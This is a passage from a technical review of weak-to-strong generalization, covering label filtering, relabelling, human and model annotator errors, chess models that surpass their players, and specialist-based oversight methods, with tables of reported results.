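The labels became more accurate as the threshold rose, but the student eventually became worse than its supervisor. Stricter filtering reduced the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. It also cut the share of questions about counting and probability from 10.79% to 4.31%. So dropping doubtful labels can remove much of a subject from training, even when the filter doesn't select by subject.

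The test had only 500 questions, so the lead over true labels at 70% could be chance, but the fall of almost 12 points at 100% is too large to be chance. Part of the fall may come from having fewer training questions. The best threshold also depended on the models. With a weaker DeepSeek supervisor it was 30%, and requiring 90% agreement gave a worse student than using no filter.

Shi and colleagues explain the result with the expansion theory. Filtering lowers the supervisor's error rate on the inputs that keep their labels, but it also leaves those inputs less similar to the ones that lose their labels, so correct labels have further to spread.

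*Trust Functions* describes a more accurate filter, a small network that uses the supervising model's internal activations to predict whether a weak label is right. The network learns from one labelled dataset, and in two of the three subject areas the researchers applied it to a different one. Of the labels it selected, 98% were right on general-knowledge questions, 95% on chess puzzles and 69% on difficult mathematics problems.

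The chess results help separate the effect of cleaner labels from the effect of choosing different puzzles. The supervisor, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. The columns show the accuracy of four students by number of parameters.

| Training data | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
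| Random puzzles matched to the filter's difficulty, weak labels | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered puzzles, true labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random puzzles, true labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

The filter favoured easier puzzles. Choosing easier puzzles without cleaner labels helped the two smaller students but not the two larger ones. But the largest student did better with true labels on the filtered puzzles than with true labels on random ones, so the choice of puzzles mattered as well. These results are averages over all test puzzles, and the experiment by Burns and colleagues shows that such an average can rise without improvement on hard puzzles.

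A supervisor who is wrong on most chess puzzles can still teach a student, because a position has many legal moves and the right one can still be the most common label among similar positions. The students also scored zero before training, so some of their improvement probably came from learning the required answer format.

### What a filter would do to the exam marker's labels

Suppose a perfect filter removed all 800 of the exam marker's wrong marks. Of the 3,200 marks left, 290 would be in statistics, so the subject's share of the training data would fall from 25% to 9%.

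Removing every wrong label doesn't necessarily leave a fair sample of the subject. If 710 of 1,000 statistics answers are good and the marker rejects all 1,000, removing the wrong labels leaves only the 290 correct rejections. A student trained on them never sees a good statistics answer accepted, and may learn to reject every statistics answer.

An imperfect filter can leave all its remaining errors in one subject. *Trust Functions* includes a way to choose a threshold so that at most a target share of the selected labels, such as 10%, are wrong, but the target applies to the whole selection rather than to each subject. In one test, this threshold kept only 16.1% of the available labels. The method also uses a model's activations, which have no obvious counterpart for a human marker. A developer would have to predict a person's mistakes from their answers, using true labels from the subjects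 where the person might fail.

### Replacing doubtful labels

A developer can avoid losing whole subjects by relabelling doubtful inputs instead of dropping them. Shi and colleagues had their trained student answer the discarded questions, then added back those it answered consistently. In the best case on MATH, accuracy rose from 34.4% to 35.2%, a gain of only four questions. In their tests on easier word problems, adding the student's answers back without this consistency check never helped.

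Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use the student's knowledge from the start in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They train a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 80%, they use the student's own answer as the label. Otherwise they keep the weak label but mix in a small share of the labels on similar questions:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the labels on similar questions

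The student was Qwen-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. The table shows PGR on science questions (SciQ), yes/no questions about a text (BoolQ) and questions that require common sense (CosmosQA).

| Supervisor | Task | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 35% |
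| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 45% |

The selective method did best in all six cases, but it also had true labels from another set of science questions, which its classifier needs. With the Qwen supervisor, training the student on the classifier's task without replacing any labels raised PGR to 64% on SciQ and 33% on BoolQ. Much of the gain on those two tasks may therefore come from the extra training rather than better labels.

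Another comparison is more relevant to the expansion theory. When Lang, Huang and Li used only the averaging over similar questions, PGR rose from 45% to 63% on SciQ and from 18% to 31% on BoolQ, but didn't change on CosmosQA. This is some evidence that labels on similar inputs can help, although the gain on SciQ was less than two percentage points of accuracy. The averaging is also too weak to reverse most wrong labels, including confident misconceptions. Even if all the similar questions have the opposite label, it can only overturn a weak label that the supervisor gave a probability below about 56%.

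The classifier also fails on some kinds of questions. An area under the ROC curve of 50% means that the classifier does no better than chance at separating questions the student will get right from those it will get wrong. After training on science questions, the classifier scored 89% on SciQ but only 48% on mathematical word problems.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar inputs

Model supervisors can also fail when their inputs differ from their training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tests this with AlexNet, an older image model, as the supervisor and a student that uses a much stronger pretrained representation. The student closed about 61% of the gap when AlexNet labelled ordinary photographs like those it was trained on. When the photographs were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted, the student did worse than AlexNet for 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

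The same pair of models also did poorly on data from new places and times. RAVEN, which learns how much weight to give each supervisor, helped but left most of the gap.

| Images | Supervisor | Student, ordinary training | Student, RAVEN with three supervisors | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| Wild animals, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
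| Tissue samples, new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, new time periods | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

For the animal and tissue images, the student could learn the task almost perfectly from true labels, yet it gained very little from weak ones. Being able to represent the true labels is therefore not enough for a student to gain much from weak supervision. Under the misfit theory, the small gains would mean that the student can also represent the supervisor's errors, and under the expansion theory, that those errors fill whole neighbourhoods. Both explanations could be right if, for example, the supervisor mistakes one species for another in nearly every picture from a particular camera.

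RAVEN gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset. The researchers also tried a separate weight for each supervisor on each image, but this did worse, apparently because the weights were harder to learn. Using one weight per supervisor is a serious limitation when the supervisors are people with different specialisms. If one marker is unreliable in statistics and another in chemistry, no single pair of weights can give the better marker more weight in both subjects.

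### Errors on inputs that the student finds easy

Most of these experiments may make weak supervision look safer than it is, because the supervisor is a small model, and small models tend to fail on questions that are also hard for large ones. People's mistakes needn't follow this pattern. For example, a person may be confused by a statistics question that a language model can answer easily. Hase and colleagues found that models did worse on questions that people rate as harder, but that different measures of difficulty were only weakly correlated.

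We can see why this matters in a simple model. Suppose each input is a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and its true label is "yes" if positive and "no" if negative. Inputs are harder the closer they are to zero. The student learns a single weight, whose sign determines which side of zero it labels "yes".

When the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student learns the right sign and makes no mistakes if the supervisor's errors are on the hardest 30% of inputs, but learns the wrong sign and gets every input wrong if they are on the easiest 30%. When the easiest inputs are mislabeled, the learned sign flips at an error rate of about 24%, because inputs far from zero have more influence on the weight.

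Unlike this simple model, a pretrained student may already know the right answer before it sees the weak labels. In a subject that the student knows and the person doesn't, the confidence loss and the selective method could work better than they do with small models as supervisors, because the student would have good answers of its own to set against the person's labels. But a developer would still need to know that the student's confidence is justified in that subject, and the classifier that worked well on science questions was no better than chance on mathematics.

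## Evidence from human labels and specialist supervisors

Most of the supervisors discussed so far have been small models or labels that researchers reversed on purpose. There is less evidence about human supervisors, but some datasets contain both true labels and labels from paid workers, so we can see where the workers went wrong.

### Where people mislabel photographs

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to label two standard sets of 50,000 small photographs each. Three workers labelled each photograph in the first set, CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, such as cat and truck. About 18% of their labels were wrong.

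To test whether these errors depended on the photograph, the researchers divided each true category into five clusters of similar images. They also created artificial errors that confused the categories at the same rates as the workers did but ignored everything else about the image. The workers' errors varied much more between clusters than the artificial ones did, so they depended on the photograph as well as its true category. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was about 2 in 10³⁶.

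All three workers gave the same label on 60.3% of the photographs and the right label on 59.8%, so they all made the same mistake on only about 0.5%. Taking the majority label halved the error rate to 9%.

The second set, CIFAR-100, has 100 categories, some of which are hard to recognize without knowing some biology. One worker labelled each photograph, and 40% of the labels were wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, so more than half the labels in each of those categories were errors. This violates a premise of Lang and colleagues' theorems if each category is treated as a group. Some of the errors are debatable, though. When a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, the official label was usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

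### Training on people's mistakes

Wei, Zhu and colleagues also trained an image network on the CIFAR-10 labels and on labels with artificial errors at the same confusion rates. The network reached 92.9% when trained on true labels.

| Labels | Accuracy of the labels | Student, human errors | Student, artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 91.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per photograph | 82.8% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
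| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 59.8% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With one worker per photograph, PGR was about 22% for human errors and 81% for artificial ones. With majority labels, the student was less accurate than its supervisors. These comparisons are approximate because the labels' accuracy was measured on the training photographs and the student's on separate test photographs. The network was also modest by today's standards, so a large pretrained student might do better.

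The network memorized human errors more easily than artificial ones, probably because people tend to mislabel misleading images. But some training methods largely removed this disadvantage. One of them, Divide-Mix, selects the labels that look correct and treats the other images much as if they were unlabeled. It reached 92.6% accuracy on the worst set of human labels, only 0.3 points below its result with artificial errors. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training did only 1.2 points worse with human errors than with artificial ones.

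### The missing breakdown by field

There appears to be no published experiment that trains a strong pretrained model on labels from people of known, uneven competence and reports the model's errors by field. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of the theories' predictions about where the model will make errors.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) report the closest result in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They asked 480 people to identify images of digits, with about six people per image, then measured students separately on images that people agreed about and images they disagreed about. The table shows the results for their most accurate network on handwritten digits.

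| Training labels | Accuracy on agreed images | Accuracy on disputed images |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 93.9% | 72.5% |
| People's majority vote | 93.5% | 69.8% |
| People's votes, with "unsure" counted as half | 95.2% | 73.7% |

Keeping the spread of votes helped most on disputed images, where a majority vote discards the disagreement. But the majority vote matched the original label on about 97% of images, so these students were much less accurate than their supervisors. Disagreement over a badly written digit is also quite different from a lack of expertise.

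Direct measurements of experts' accuracy by field also seem scarce. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions in many subjects, and found, for example, a medical question whose published answer placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem. Wrong answers made up 97% of the answer defects in biology and medicine and 89% in mathematics. But these are shares of the defects found, so they don't measure how often the question writers were wrong in each subject.

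Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to design better measurements. Their basic model is

label = true value + difficulty of the item + tendency of the person + passing noise

Asking the same person again helps to average out passing noise, such as a slip caused by tiredness. Averaging out a personal tendency requires asking other people, and even that doesn't remove an error that the item causes in everyone. Researchers found evidence for all three sources of error in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and for a fourth using an extended version of the model. The basic version gives each person a single tendency, so it can't describe someone who is reliable in history but not in statistics. To measure that difference, researchers would need several people to label items in several fields, with true labels in each.

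### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Chess provides better evidence that a model can surpass the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in games between human players. They gave each model only games by players below a certain rating and no information about which moves were good.

| Highest player rating in the training data | Model's rating at its best |
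|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no higher than its players |

The improvement depends on how the model chooses its moves. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest divide evenly between four bad ones. A model that reproduces these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the most common move plays it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that when each move is equally likely to come from any player, a model that reproduces the frequencies can't beat the best player. In their experiments, the models surpassed their players only when they strongly favoured the most likely moves.

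This works like the earlier majority vote, so it needs players who make different mistakes. The researchers found that the higher-rated group's moves varied less, and suggest that this is why the third model didn't improve. They describe a 1000-rated player as something like a noisy 1500-rated player, but say a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy 2000-rated one. If that is right, pooling removed individual blunders but not the players' shared limits of understanding.

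This evidence comes from real people, but a rating averages over whole games. The gains came mostly from large improvements in a few positions, and the ratings don't show whether the model kept its players' weaknesses in some kinds of position.

The same paper has a theorem about specialists who are right in their own field and answer at random elsewhere. Suppose ten people answer a question with four options, and one knows the answer while nine guess. The right answer gets 32.5% of the votes on average and each wrong one gets 22.5%, so one specialist is enough to make the right answer the most common, given plenty of similar questions. But if two of the nine share a misconception instead of guessing, their wrong answer gets 37.5% on average and the right one gets 27.5%.

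### Specialists who mostly label what they know

In a follow-up, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, observe that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. A model can still do well if people comment more often on subjects they understand. For two experts, a and b, the model can beat both only if

the average of (a's accuracy − b's accuracy) × (a's share of labels − b's share of labels) > 0

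where the average is over inputs. Whoever is better on an input must therefore tend to supply more of the labels for such inputs.

For example, suppose one marker is right 90% of the time in statistics and 30% in chemistry, and a second marker has the reverse accuracies. Each averages 60% across the two fields. If each supplies 80% of the labels in their stronger field, 78% of all the labels are right. If each labels half of each field, 60% are right, and if each supplies 80% of the labels in their weaker field, 42% are right.

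Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who wrote about a network of invented facts. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered almost perfectly, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. But each expert's false beliefs seem to have been drawn separately, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when many experts repeat the same misconception.

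Another test used questions that no single expert could answer because each combined facts from two fields. The student got 34% right, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple shortcut got 20%. So a student can answer some questions that none of its specialist supervisors could, but in this test it still needed a specialist for each part.

### When several markers share a gap

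To see how much overlap matters, suppose five people mark every statistics answer and the student learns the majority mark. A competent marker is right 95% of the time, and one with a misconception is right 30%.

| Markers with the misconception | Majority right, if their errors are independent | Majority right, if they always give the same mark as each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | – |
| 1 | 99.0% | – |
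| 2 | 92.7% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 30.0% |

Pooling the five markers' marks nearly eliminates their gaps if each marker's gap is in a different field, because every field is then in the second row. Pooling doesn't help if all five have the same gap, however accurate they are elsewhere.

Once a fourth marker adopts the misconception, only one competent marker is left, whose marks alone would be 95% accurate. A developer who knows which marker this is can use that person's marks alone for statistics. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to finding that person, since the best statistician may be worse than the others in every other field. Li and Cai also showed that even the supervisor with the most accurate labels isn't always the best one for the student.

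### Choosing a specialist for each image

*Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) presents a method for choosing a supervisor without true labels. The supervisors were models based on AlexNet, each specializing in some of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. The student first learns from a generalist. It then predicts the category of each photograph, and the method assigns the specialist whose answer is closest to that prediction. The method drops specialist labels that differ too much from the student's predictions, and the student trains on the rest.

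With perfect assignment, each doubling of the number of specialists raised label accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Using the student's guesses instead gave about two thirds of that gain. With eight specialists, the full method improved PGR by more than 15% over a single supervisor.

Part of the ImageNet gain may come from how the specialists divide the work. Choosing the right one of the eight specialists narrows the answer from 1,000 categories to 125, but choosing a human specialist in statistics gives no such clue about whether an answer is right. A second test is closer to human specialisms because it assigned six supervisors to different styles of image, such as sketches and photographs. PGR improved by 14% to 17% in the second test.

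Unlike RAVEN, this method can choose a different supervisor for each image, which is an advantage when supervisors have different gaps. But it chooses based on the student's current predictions. If the student has already learned an error from the generalist, the method will tend to choose a specialist whose labels match that error and drop labels that contradict it.

### Ruling out an answer in one's own field

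A specialist can be useful without knowing the right answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease but not know what the patient does have. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such judgements to estimate an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Each question has K options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether their option is the right one. A "yes" gives the answer, and a "no" rules out one option. Let q be the share of the "no" questions on which the AI system avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. Then

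estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

The formula works because a right answer never matches the ruled-out option, while a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). Suppose there are 300 such questions with four options each, and the system chooses the ruled-out option on 20 of them. Each wrong answer had a one in three chance of matching the ruled-out option, so the system probably made about 60 mistakes and is about 80% accurate. The formula gives the same result, since q is 280/300.

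Each "no" carries less information than a full answer. To match the precision of n true labels, a developer needs

n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

judgements, where A is the system's accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many in this example, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the accuracy estimated from 300 "no" judgements averaged 77.0%, close to the 78.0% measured with all the true labels, but the three estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining true labels with "no" judgements gave an estimate of 78.0% and reduced the estimated standard deviation within a run to 1.8 points, from 2.4 with true labels alone. Yin and colleagues also used the judgements to score designs in an automated search for better AI systems. The systems it found beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts,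 though the search itself may explain part of that advantage.

The researchers simulated the specialists in these experiments by generating judgements from the true answers, so the judgements were always right. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If 5% of the "no" judgements in the four-option example wrongly rule out the right answer, the estimate falls from 80% to 69%. The paper cites existing methods for noisy and biased judgements of this kind, but doesn't test them with people.

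### AI annotators that fail in clusters

Researchers know more about where AI annotators fail, because a model can cheaply label thousands of inputs with known answers. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how accurately a language model sorted items such as research papers by topic. On computer-science papers about databases, it was right 64.7% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 81.0% in one cluster of similar papers to 21.6% in another, where a majority vote would usually be wrong. The gap between a topic's best and worst clusters averaged more than 50 percentage points on four of the five datasets and 14 points on the fifth.

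*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) likewise found that errors generated with a language model repeatedly fell on the same items across ten runs.

These results may not apply to people. When Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to relabel ambiguous digits that a model had generated and labelled, the most common label changed on about a third of the images. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) reports that some kinds of simulated error resemble human disagreement more closely than others, and that mild corruptions generally come closest. But simulated errors that resemble people's disagreements about photographs may not resemble their misconceptions about statistics.

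Thapaliya and colleagues estimate an annotator's reliability in each cluster without true labels, by checking how often similar or linked items received the same label. Their method requires more confidence to extend labels into unreliable clusters, and more evidence to overturn labels in reliable ones. Students averaged 76.6% accuracy over the five datasets, against 75.4% for the best earlier method. Estimating reliability added only about half a percentage point of accuracy, and nearly all of that gain disappeared when the researchers used one estimate per topic instead of one per cluster.

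They acknowledge that the method can trust a cluster too much when neighbouring items share a mistake. On the ring of 1,000 exam answers, a wrong mark in the middle of the block matches all 20 of its neighbours, while a correct mark among scattered errors matches only 16, so the method would trust the block more. Adding more markers with the same misconception would only increase the agreement. The developer needs true labels or a marker without the misconception to discover the mistake.
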